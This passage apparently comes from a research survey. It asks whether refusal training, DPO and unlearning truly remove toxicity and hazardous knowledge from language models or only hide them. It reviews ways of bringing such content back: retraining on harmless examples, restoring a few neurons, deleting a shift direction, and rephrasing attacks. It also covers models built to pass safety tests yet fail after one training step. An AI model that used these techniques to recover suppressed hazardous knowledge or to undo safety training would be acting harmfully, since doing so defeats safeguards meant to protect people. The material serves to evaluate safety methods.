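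The main lesson about removal is that a failed intervention doesn't prove the content is gone. If training methods build refusal differently, an intervention that reverses it in one model may do little in another, even if both kept the same content. For example, adjusting a single attention head in the Gemma model after plain fine-tuning had little effect, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that other components compensated. Someone who tried only that intervention might have concluded that there was nothing left to recover. Their comparison covers only models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, and it leaves out reinforcement learning, so it can't show what kind of refusal RLHF with PPO builds.

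### Interventions that create what they find

A successful intervention can also mislead, because a strong enough push can make a model do things it would never do by itself. Nguyen and colleagues steered their Llama models and tested them on general knowledge questions. The plainly fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 35.5% without steering to 16.5% at a moderate strength and 0% at a higher one. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Steering at such strengths is weak evidence of what a model normally does.

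Even gentler interventions can put a model into a state that no real text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with states made of two numbers that, on real inputs, always lie within a distance of 1 from zero. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are possible, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from zero. They found similar departures in real models with three common methods. Some are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate hidden pathways that the model never uses on ordinary text.

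*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how such a pathway can produce the expected answer. Suppose a tiny network copies its input to units 1 and 3 and always keeps unit 2 at zero. Its output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect. An input of 4 gives units (4, 0, 4) and an output of 4, and an input of 10 gives (10, 0, 10) and an output of 10. A researcher runs the network on 4 but replaces the state's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from the run on 10. The units become (7, 3, 4), and the output is 4 + 2 × 3, or 10. The researcher would probably conclude that the network normally uses this direction, but in unmodified runs all the information reaches the output through unit 3.

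How often this happens in language models seems to depend on how researchers choose the intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models and ran 1.4 million interventions on grammar and pronoun tasks. When they used training to find the most effective direction, 81% to 100% of successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on planted pathways, as long as those pathways caused unusual activity in single neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful interventions almost never depended on such activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on the grammar task did, in a test that excluded the directions the model normally uses.

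By this standard, the evidence from interventions on GPT-2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku is fairly sound. Lee and colleagues chose their seven neurons because the patterns resembled a probe, and Goel and colleagues chose a feature because of how it interacted with attention heads. Neither team trained the intervention to produce the output they were looking for. The evidence for circuits in base models is more doubtful because Yu and colleagues did train their intervention to produce the output they were looking for.

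An unusual pathway is less of a problem for testing removal, though, than for explaining how a model normally works. If an intervention supplies no content and the model still produces an accurate recipe, the recipe must have been in the model, even if it reached the output by a route the model never normally uses. The tiny network doesn't meet this condition, because the number 10 came from the run that the researcher copied. The more serious worry is that an intervention can favour certain tokens, such as swear words, and so make almost any model write them.

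Repeating an intervention with random directions or neurons tests whether merely disturbing the model's states changes refusal. In *Angular Steering* (2025), steering with entirely random directions had little or no effect on refusal in five of six models, so disturbance alone doesn't usually change it. This control can show that the chosen direction has an effect that random ones lack, but not that the direction is specific to refusal. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering towards an unrelated trait can also weaken refusals, apparently because the trait's direction overlaps with the refusal direction.

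The other is a control model that was never exposed to the unwanted content, which none of these studies includes. For GPT-2, researchers would pretrain a copy on text without insults, find the neurons most similar to the toxic ones, and amplify them in the same way. If the copy also wrote insults where they fit the context, the original result would be weak evidence about what survived DPO. This seems unlikely, because nothing in the copy's training would produce neurons that promote insults in those contexts. But without this control, we can't tell whether the DPO-trained model kept all the structure behind its toxicity or only enough for strong amplification to produce insults.

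The same applies to Tam's result, in which steering made Llama 3.1 write partisan text. The names of suitable politicians and think tanks must have come from the model, but the partisan tone could have come partly from the steering.

### Small models and lost dispositions

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, on a few thousand pairs. Leading models are far larger and go through much more post-training, including long periods of reinforcement learning. An offset made of tiny changes may be typical only of short training that strongly constrains the model to stay close to its starting point. In the larger models that Yang and colleagues tested, toxic neurons contributed less than in GPT-2, although the training was similarly light. Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through full training for public use, but it is also well behind current models.

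The two main results also concern different things. Claude 3.5 Haiku withheld facts that it would state in another context, while GPT-2 lost a tendency to write insults. In one sense this loss was real, because a disposition to insult people consists partly of where the model's internal states normally lie, and training moved those states away from the region where the toxic neurons become active. Removal, as defined here, concerns the structure behind the content, and amplifying seven neurons out of 98,000 shows that most of that structure was still in place. But developers who only want a model that doesn't insult people in normal use could reasonably say that DPO changed the disposition, even though the vocabulary remained.

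This distinction doesn't help with hazardous knowledge, because the facts themselves are the problem. Researchers could test for those facts by adapting the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could write two-option questions about technical details that a model refuses to discuss in any context, suppress the refusal feature, and compare the model's accuracy with that of a control model never exposed to those details. A score well above the control's would show that refusal training had left the knowledge in place.

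## How quickly retraining brings suppressed content back

A steering experiment can fail because the researchers intervened in the wrong part of the model. Retraining avoids this problem because researchers don't need to know where in the model the content might be. They train the model a little further, and the training makes whatever changes bring the content back. They then compare how much training this takes with how much it takes to teach the same content to a control model that was never exposed to it.

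### Why the ratio matters more than the recovery

Suppose researchers retrain three models until each produces some suppressed content in half of its answers. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Suppressed content | Examples the trained model needs | Examples the control needs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure technical facts | 200 | 20,000 | 0.01 |
| A sarcastic tone | 200 | 220 | 0.91 |
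| A rare language | 15,000 | 300,000 | 0.05 |

The technical facts and the sarcastic tone return equally quickly. But the return of sarcasm is almost no evidence of what training left behind, because 220 examples are enough to teach it to a model that never had it. The control needs 100 times as many examples as the trained model to learn the facts, so the trained model must have kept most of what it needed. The rare language returns slowly, but the trained model needs only 0.05 times as many examples as the control, so much of the language was still there. A researcher who stopped after 1,000 examples might have reported that it was gone.

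The ratio also depends on the threshold researchers choose, because the control may eventually catch up, as it did in Jain and colleagues' experiment with children's stories. It can exceed 1 if training made relearning harder, as seems to have happened in the insecure code experiment.

### Refusals that come undone

Researchers have repeatedly undone refusals with brief further training, sometimes on harmless examples, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues note in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026). This shows that refusals are fragile, but a model that stops refusing to explain how to make a poison may still not know how. Recovery after training on harmless examples is more informative than recovery after training on harmful ones, because harmless examples can't teach the model the recipe. Even then, someone has to check that the answers are accurate and not just harmful.

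The type of retraining matters too. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models by reinforcement learning with simulated users, some of whom rewarded the models for encouraging harmful choices such as taking up smoking. The models learned only from their own answers, an approach called on-policy training. Under this kind of training, the models' existing safe behavior protected them, though far from completely. Training on answers from elsewhere bypassed that protection. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in a simulated therapy setting but more in the other two settings.

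The buffer probably exists because on-policy training can only strengthen what a model already writes, and a model with good safety training rarely writes anything harmful. So if on-policy training fails to bring content back, that is weak evidence that the content was removed. Training on examples the model didn't write is a harder test of removal.

The choice of retraining examples can also change the result. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) started with a Llama 2 chat model that had learned facts about 200 fictitious authors. They used several unlearning methods to suppress everything about 10 of the authors, then retrained the model on harmless data. They then tested whether it could supply an author's full name from details such as birthplace and date of birth.

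Retraining on other facts about the same 10 authors did little, although this text contained their names. Retraining on questions that asked for the full names of different authors brought the suppressed names back much more reliably. With one unlearning method, the text about the same authors restored no names after many steps, while the questions about other authors restored them in only a few. The restored names did not appear in those questions, so they must have come from the model. A researcher who chose the retraining text by topic alone could have concluded that unlearning had removed the names.

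### Why a model might spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a theory of why safety training is so easy to reverse. It starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent. With a suitable code, a token to which a model gives probability p takes about

−log₂ p bits

to store. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1/8 takes three. Training that makes a text more probable therefore also shortens its compressed form.

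A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well. If it trains on a huge dataset and a small one, it saves the most bits overall by fitting the huge one. Ji and colleagues treat pretraining text as the huge dataset and alignment data as the small one, then calculate what happens when a little new data disturbs the model. Up to a constant factor, they find that

pretraining data size × change in fit to pretraining data = alignment data size × change in fit to alignment data

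where the change in fit is a change in KL divergence. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the same disturbance would damage the model's fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They call the effect elasticity.

The argument explains why a few hundred examples might undo alignment, but it assumes the model trained on all the data mixed together. Developers do pretraining first and alignment afterwards, and the order can matter. Under the theorem, the fit to *both* datasets also gets worse, so a model that loses its alignment quickly has not necessarily returned to its old behaviour. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset, which they have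 not tested.

They looked for elasticity in two kinds of experiment. In one, they fine-tuned base models on example answers and saved three snapshots during training. They then trained each earlier snapshot on answers from a later one, and each later snapshot on answers from an earlier one. Training later snapshots on earlier snapshots' answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier snapshots may simply have written more predictable text.

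The other experiment by Ji and colleagues is more relevant to removal. They trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models that had trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but became less safe than the others after training on unsafe answers. Their scores fell quickly and then levelled off. The initial fall was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

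Unsafe answers returned faster after ten times as much safety training. If the training gradually erased whatever produces those answers, they should have returned more slowly, so the result is evidence against gradual erasure, at least for this kind of supervised training. But the experiment had no control model that had never been exposed to the unsafe answers, and other explanations are possible. The safe and unsafe answers came from the same dataset, so extra training on safe ones may have made the models better at learning anything in that format. Larger models also tend to learn material faster, whether or not they have seen it before.

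### Retraining on some facts and testing others

When researchers retrain a model on the content they want to recover, the retraining may teach it that content. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem. They suppressed a set of facts in a model that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest.

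Suppose one of the held-out questions is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Learning the dates of a few hundred other events doesn't help answer it. But if the model still has the date and has only learned to withhold or scramble such answers, training on the other events may undo the suppression for the held-out questions too. If the model improves on those questions more than a model without the facts could, the extra improvement must come from information it already had.

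The design also fits Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal. They count a fact as removed only if the model's parameters after unlearning would not predictably differ if the fact were different. For example, if a model had lost the year the World Health Organization was founded, its parameters would not predictably differ if that year were 1949 instead of 1948.

They tested Llama 3 8B with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing at a time. The facts came from lists of historical events, a general knowledge exam and WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They used three unlearning methods. One lowers the probability of text containing the facts, one trains the model on wrong answers, and one, called RMU, pushes the model's internal states in a random direction when it processes the facts. They measured success with

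recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had done little damage to the model's other knowledge. Retraining could still recover accuracy on the historical events even after RMU had damaged the model so badly that it did no better than chance on the material it was supposed to retain.

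A recovery rate of 88% slightly overstates how much the model has regained, because a model can guess some answers correctly. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. A model that had lost all the facts would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%, so the model has regained roughly four fifths of the gap between chance and the original score.

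Two further experiments make the test more convincing. In one, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them by training only the second half. The model had to still contain the birthdays, because the suppression didn't change the layers that stored them. Suppression lowered accuracy to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays quickly raised it to 83% on the others. So the test can find facts that researchers know a model has kept.

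In the other, they taught the model invented birthdays and then applied the unlearning methods as usual. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is close to guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. A model that had never seen them scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining. So retraining doesn't always recover unlearned facts, and facts learned during brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Results on fictitious authors also call for caution, because models learned about them in the same way.

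The test can also miss facts that a model has kept. If each fact were hidden in a different part of the model, retraining on some might not help recover the rest. The test works only for independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with another.

Unlearning methods have since improved on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about cybersecurity, on which the original model scored 57.6%. After RMU the model scored 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. After the most robust combination of newer methods it scored 25.9%, and retraining raised this only to 31.6%, with almost no loss of general knowledge. High recovery is therefore not inevitable. But the team designed their method around changes that retraining reverses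 slowly, so some of the improvement may be resistance instead of removal. (They argue that even unlimited retraining would not reliably reverse these changes.)

Deeb and Roger tested methods meant to delete facts from a model, and those methods mostly failed. They didn't test refusal training, but it isn't designed to delete facts, so it probably leaves at least as much knowledge in the model.

### Models that never saw the content

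In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained a control, which most groups can't afford to do. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, a filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list related to dangerous biology, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The third had a weaker filter in the last stage of pretraining, which kept documents with those terms if a classifier judged them harmless.

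The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, the team had to make sure that scores reflected what the models knew. Always choosing the longest answer would get 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

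The team then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps. Models with safeguards added after pretraining recovered the knowledge with less than about a tenth of the training needed by the filtered models, which serve as the control. The safeguards were versions of circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal states when it processes a particular subject.

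Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. If the articles had taught the subject, the filtered models should have improved too, so the knowledge that returned must have survived circuit breaking.

This is strong evidence that circuit breaking redirects probability without removing knowledge. It is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because the biology experiments didn't include a model with refusal training. Researchers could now test refusal training fairly easily by training the unfiltered model to refuse questions about dangerous biology, then retraining it alongside the filtered models as controls.

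The filtered models' resistance to retraining is also limited. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training, and that someone able to do 100 steps could probably do many more. They think good training data is a bigger obstacle, since creating the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. Although the filtered models lacked facts about dangerous biology, they could answer questions about it when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so a safeguard meant to limit factual knowledge has to be tested without such passages.

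Filtering works much less well for toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues retrained models that another group had pretrained on text filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain than models pretrained on unfiltered text. They suspect that the difference lies in precision. A scientific fact appears in only a small share of documents, and a model can't state it correctly without having learned it, whereas almost any fluent model can be rude.

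Retraining is therefore a good test for hazardous knowledge, but a much weaker test of whether RLHF has removed a tendency to insult people, as with the sarcastic tone in the invented example. Evidence such as the amplified neurons in GPT-2 is more useful for that question.

### Copying outputs into a fresh network

To filter pretraining text, someone must first find the unwanted documents. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested an alternative that uses distillation, which trains one network to match another's output probabilities. They distilled models that had learned Korean and then gone through unlearning, as well as a model that had never seen Korean.

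The suppressed models quickly relearned Korean when retrained on it. Fresh networks trained to match the suppressed models' outputs behaved much like them before retraining, but relearned Korean far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The results were similar for models that had learned arithmetic and then had multiplication and division suppressed. Training on the suppressed models' outputs had transferred little of whatever allowed those models to relearn quickly.

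Distillation also helped less when the unlearning method had suppressed the content less well. One method left the arithmetic model getting 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% for the best method, and did more damage to addition and subtraction. This could matter for refusal training because, as the output probabilities showed, a model that refuses can still favour the right continuation once a harmful answer has begun. A fresh network trained to match those probabilities might learn some of the harmful content along with the refusals, though Lee, Foote and colleagues didn't test this.

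They also tried a compromise between keeping the old parameters and starting again. They damaged a suppressed model by shrinking its parameters and adding random noise, then repaired it by training it to match the undamaged version. With more damage, the unwanted ability returned more slowly, but the repair took more compute. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear. This is consistent with suppression leaving the ability spread throughout the parameters, since a small, localised remnant would probably have disappeared more abruptly.

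In small models with about 100 million parameters, the method at its strongest gave as much resistance to relearning as retraining from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model that Google had already pretrained, it slowed the return of hazardous knowledge but lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by almost five points. The team attribute this partly to too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

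### One step on harmless data

All these experiments measure how much retraining it takes to bring suppressed content back. Bakman and colleagues produced versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B that passed standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy, but failed them after just one training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Test | Ordinary model, before and after | Fragile model, before and after |
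|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 97.5%, 97.3% | 95.4%, 8.5% |
| Correct answers to trivia questions | 58.8%, 58.2% | 54.9%, 6.2% |
| Leakage of information it should withhold | 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% |

The information in the last row concerned fictitious authors. Thirty-two unrelated examples can't have taught the model anything about them, so it must have kept the information even though it revealed none of it in the tests. A control model that had never seen the information could not have recovered it from those examples in any number of steps.

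Bakman and colleagues also prove a general result. For any forbidden behaviour and any update data, two models can give identical answers to every possible question, yet one stays safe after a training step on that data and the other doesn't. So no test that examines only a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after an update, because the update acts on the parameters, which the answers don't reveal. The capacity to hide such behaviour also grows with the number of parameters. The team report in a short summary of the work that the failures persist over hundreds of further training steps.

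A model could refuse every request for unwanted content, assign that content low probability, and score well on indirect tests, yet still retain all of it. To rule this out, researchers have to examine the model's parameters or internal states, or train it further and see how quickly the content returns.

However, the result doesn't show that RLHF produces models like these. Bakman and colleagues created the fragility deliberately and don't claim that it is common after normal training. The ordinary Llama model hardly changed after the same step. When the step used mathematics problems instead of general instructions, even the fragile model answered 92.3% of the same harmful requests safely, so a developer who tried only that step would have missed the problem.

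## Whether methods designed to delete content succeed

It isn't very surprising that knowledge survives refusal training, which wasn't designed to delete it. But if unlearning methods, which are designed to delete knowledge, mostly fail too, the cause is probably something about training a finished model rather than anything specific to RLHF. Deeb and Roger's retraining tests already suggested this. Studies from 2026 add detail about how unlearned models retain facts, and about a few methods that seem to remove more.

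### What unlearning trains for

Refusal training only has to make refusals more probable. Unlearning starts from a collection of texts and aims for a model that behaves as if it had never read them but is otherwise the same. Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write as

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

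The retain loss penalises changes in how the model handles other text, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. NPO, short for negative preference optimization, lowers the probability of unwanted answers relative to a reference model, so it is roughly DPO without the preferred answers. RMU, which Deeb and Roger tested, acts on the model's internal states:

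forget loss = sum over tokens of ‖h − c·u‖²

Here h is the state at a token of the unwanted text, u is a direction that the researchers pick at random, and c sets how far along u the state should be. A model could bring this loss to zero by detecting the topic and replacing its state with c·u, without losing any facts.

The unlearning method RMU was introduced in 2024 together with WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. According to the paper's abstract, RMU reduced WMDP scores while maintaining general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science. A model that had only learned to overwrite its internal state on dangerous topics would show both results, so they don't establish that RMU deleted the knowledge.

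### Right answers behind low scores

Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined whether facts survive in public models that had gone through unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

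The usual test gives a model a question with four options and records which letter it picks. Some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

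A multiple-choice score based on answer letters can differ from one based on the text of the answers because a letter is a single token. Training that makes A, B, C and D equally likely lowers the usual letter-based score to chance, even if the model still gives the text of the right answer ten times the probability of any wrong one.

The count of 14 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because some questions may be easy to guess, as O'Brien and colleagues found with WMDP's biology questions. Suppose a model originally got 60 of 100 questions right, half of them because the wording gave the answer away. If it then lost every fact, it would still get those 30 right, plus about a quarter of the other 30 by luck. That is more than 60% of its original correct answers, which counts as "most" of them. Only a comparison with a model never exposed to the facts would show how much of the result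 is due to guessing.

### How the models suppress an answer

The evidence from inside the models doesn't depend on guessing. 新智元 describes two ways in which unlearning had kept right answers from coming out.

In some models, cybersecurity text scrambles the internal computation, and the answer never forms properly. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test seem to work this way. A loss like RMU's also favours this behaviour.

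In models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) or a method called TAR, the answer seems to form about halfway through the layers and then be overtaken by other candidates near the output, which is disconnection in the sense used earlier. Training had raised the activity of a group of neurons that are normally active on all text, by a factor of 3 to 50 for most of these methods and up to several hundred for TAR.

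If researchers check unlearning with a probe in the middle layers, the probe would probably find the answer in a model that suppresses it in the late layers. In a model that scrambles its states on the topic, the same probe might find nothing, and the researchers could conclude that the facts were gone when they were still in the parameters.

Shone and Dunlap then tried to reverse the suppression. In several models, they restored a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their settings before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. Those settings came from the original model, but the restored neurons were probably too few to contain the answers themselves, because one fact usually involves more neurons than that. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons to make a model get facts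 wrong. For 15 of 18 facts, this took between 44 and 273 neurons, by 新智元's account. If unlearning had deleted hundreds of cybersecurity facts, restoring a few dozen neurons could hardly have brought back more than one or two.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence because it added nothing to the models. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the models' internal states in a common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers deleted only this direction. The right answer then ranked first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. Deleting one direction can't supply the answers to hundreds of questions, so the models must have kept them.

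A low score on the stricter test does not prove removal either. Nine models no longer ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had known, so they might seem to have lost that knowledge for good. 新智元 does not name them, but if the percentages for K-FADE and CUT refer to the same questions, the nine included models treated with those methods, and these had kept most of the answers.

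The NPO result is the most relevant to RLHF because NPO's loss is very similar to DPO's. This similarity makes it more plausible that DPO can also leave an answer intact in the middle layers. But NPO lowers the probability of a whole subject without training an alternative response, whereas preference training supplies a refusal. Goel and colleagues ruled out a late switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model's response to harm interfered earlier, in the attention heads. Refusal training may therefore suppress answers through a different mechanism.

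### Asking the question differently

Adjusting neurons requires access to a model's parameters, which most users don't have. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested how much of an unlearned set of facts could be recovered through prompts alone. Microsoft Research presented the study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026).

A team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft used TOFU, a benchmark of 20 questions on each of 200 fictitious authors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all the authors, then applied six unlearning methods to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Unlike most tests of removal, TOFU includes a control model trained only on the other authors. A measure called Forget Quality compares the unlearned model's behaviour with the control's on questions about the authors it was meant to forget.

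Two of the six methods only add material to the prompt, leaving the parameters unchanged. Their Forget Quality fell to nearly zero as the number of authors grew. The other four (NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers) change the parameters, and several scored above 0.91. On plain questions, these models behaved very much like a model that had never been trained on text about the authors.

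The team then attacked the four methods with the 40 questions about two authors the models were meant to forget. Another language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised its attempts when they failed. A judge model scored how much of the true answer each of the 1,280 responses revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. The attacks succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% against the model without unlearning.

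The attack results suggest that unlearning had removed very little and that Forget Quality had measured only how the models respond to plain questions, but they may overstate how much the models still knew. The threshold of 0.2 is low, and some attacks offer answer options or begin a passage for the model to complete, so a response could score above it through a lucky guess or details in the prompt. The team checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The best comparison would be to run the same attacks on TOFU's control model, since anything it appears to reveal about authors it never read about must be guesswork.

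Translating the plain questions into seven other languages had much less effect, with only 2.95% of the responses leaking information. But a small model that learned these facts from English text may never have been able to give them in Hindi or Arabic, even before unlearning, so the low rate doesn't necessarily show that the forgetting extends across languages.

### Erasing toxicity token by token

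*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduced REPO, which, unlike the methods described so far, directly trains a model to stop representing wanted and unwanted content differently. REPO uses the same kind of data as DPO, with a harmless and a toxic continuation for each prompt. It compares the model's internal states as the model processes the two continuations, whereas DPO compares the continuations' probabilities.

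During training, a small extra network called a discriminator reads the last layer's state at each token and estimates whether the token belongs to a toxic text. The discriminator learns to get this right, and the language model learns to make it fail. The language model minimises

α × retain loss − (1 − α) × discriminator loss

The retain loss is the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, computed at each token of harmless text. The discriminator's loss at a token is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the states contain no information about the label, the discriminator can do no better than give each label 50%, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The model computes next-token probabilities from the last layer's state. If that state were the same partway through an insult as partway through a polite sentence, the model would continue the insult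 as if the text were polite.

The researchers compared REPO with DPO and three unlearning methods on GPT-2 medium and Gemma-2B. They then tried to restore the toxicity by retraining the models, deleting the average shift that training had caused in their internal states, and optimising prompts against each model. The table shows average toxicity on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

| | GPT-2, REPO | GPT-2, DPO | Gemma, REPO | Gemma, DPO |
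|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After training | 0.206 | 0.224 | 0.215 | 0.244 |
| Retrained on 10 toxic examples | 0.294 | 0.357 | 0.257 | 0.304 |
| Retrained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0.207 | 0.237 | 0.216 | 0.304 |
| Average shift deleted | 0.308 | 0.315 | 0.217 | 0.248 |
| Optimised prompts | 0.208 | 0.660 | 0.217 | 0.269 |

REPO reduced toxicity slightly more than DPO, and the reduction lasted better. Ten toxic examples brought back 29% of the toxicity that GPT-2 had lost through REPO, and 46% of what it had lost through DPO. In Gemma, the figures were 15% and 25%. Harmless examples had almost no effect on the REPO models, but they restored as much toxicity in Gemma's DPO model as toxic examples did. Since harmless text can't teach a model to write insults, this would be good evidence that DPO had only redirected probability. (The two figures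 are identical to three decimal places, and so are those on the paper's other dataset, so there may be an error in the table.)

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues conclude that REPO removes the features that make toxic text possible, whereas earlier methods only mask them. Their measurements inside the model partly support this. REPO changed the parameters more than DPO did. It altered the model's states mostly at the toxic words and in the later layers, and it changed the activity of the most toxic neurons much more than DPO or NPO did. Training on averages over several tokens instead of on single tokens spread the changes out and made the results worse.

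In GPT-2, deleting the average shift restored 33% of the REPO model's lost toxicity and 31% of the DPO model's, which is harder to reconcile with erasure. Part of REPO's effect in GPT-2 therefore seems to be a shift in the internal states that researchers can undo, like the offset that Lee, Bai and colleagues found after DPO. The discriminator also uses only the last layer, so earlier layers may still distinguish toxic text from harmless text.

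None of these comparisons includes a control model that was never trained on toxic text. Such a model might also learn toxicity quickly, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text from pretraining data did not consistently slow relearning. The retraining results could therefore understate how close REPO comes to removal. The largest model in the experiments, Gemma-2B, is also very small by current standards.

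### Facts and insults

Researchers have used RMU and similar methods against both hazardous knowledge and toxicity. Atil and colleagues argue that the two need different methods. The kind of loss they used for hazardous knowledge lowered toxicity by only 2–3%, while a loss they designed for toxicity lowered it by 6–24%.

To build that loss, they trained probes for toxicity at several layers of each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions that the probes found at different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, so no single direction captured toxicity throughout the network. The new forget loss adds up, over nine layers,

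(state at the last token of a toxic text · that layer's toxic direction)²

It reaches zero when the states have no component in any of the nine directions.

The team compared methods by multiplying a score for forgetting by a score for general knowledge, after adjusting accuracy on multiple-choice questions for guessing. For example, a model with 62.5% accuracy on general knowledge scores 0.5, because 62.5% is halfway between chance (25%) and a perfect score. If its toxicity is 0.3, it scores 0.7 for forgetting, and its combined score is 0.35.

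| Model | Hazardous knowledge: original | RMU | New loss | Toxicity: original | RMU | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU never improved the toxicity score, while the loss designed for toxicity improved it in every model, though only slightly in three of the four. This supports the view that one method doesn't suit both problems. But the toxicity loss acts on many layers at once, whereas RMU normally acts on one, so the number of layers may matter as much as the kind of content.

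Another possible explanation is how RMU works. It disrupts a model's internal states when the model processes unwanted text. A question about malware already contains the topic that can trigger this disruption, but the prompts in toxicity tests are often harmless openings that the model continues with toxic text. In those cases, there is no toxic text to trigger the disruption until the model has written some.

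These scores measure what the models output, so they can't show whether facts or toxicity were removed or only made less likely to appear. They are consistent with the results from filtering pretraining data, which also differed between facts and toxicity.

### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

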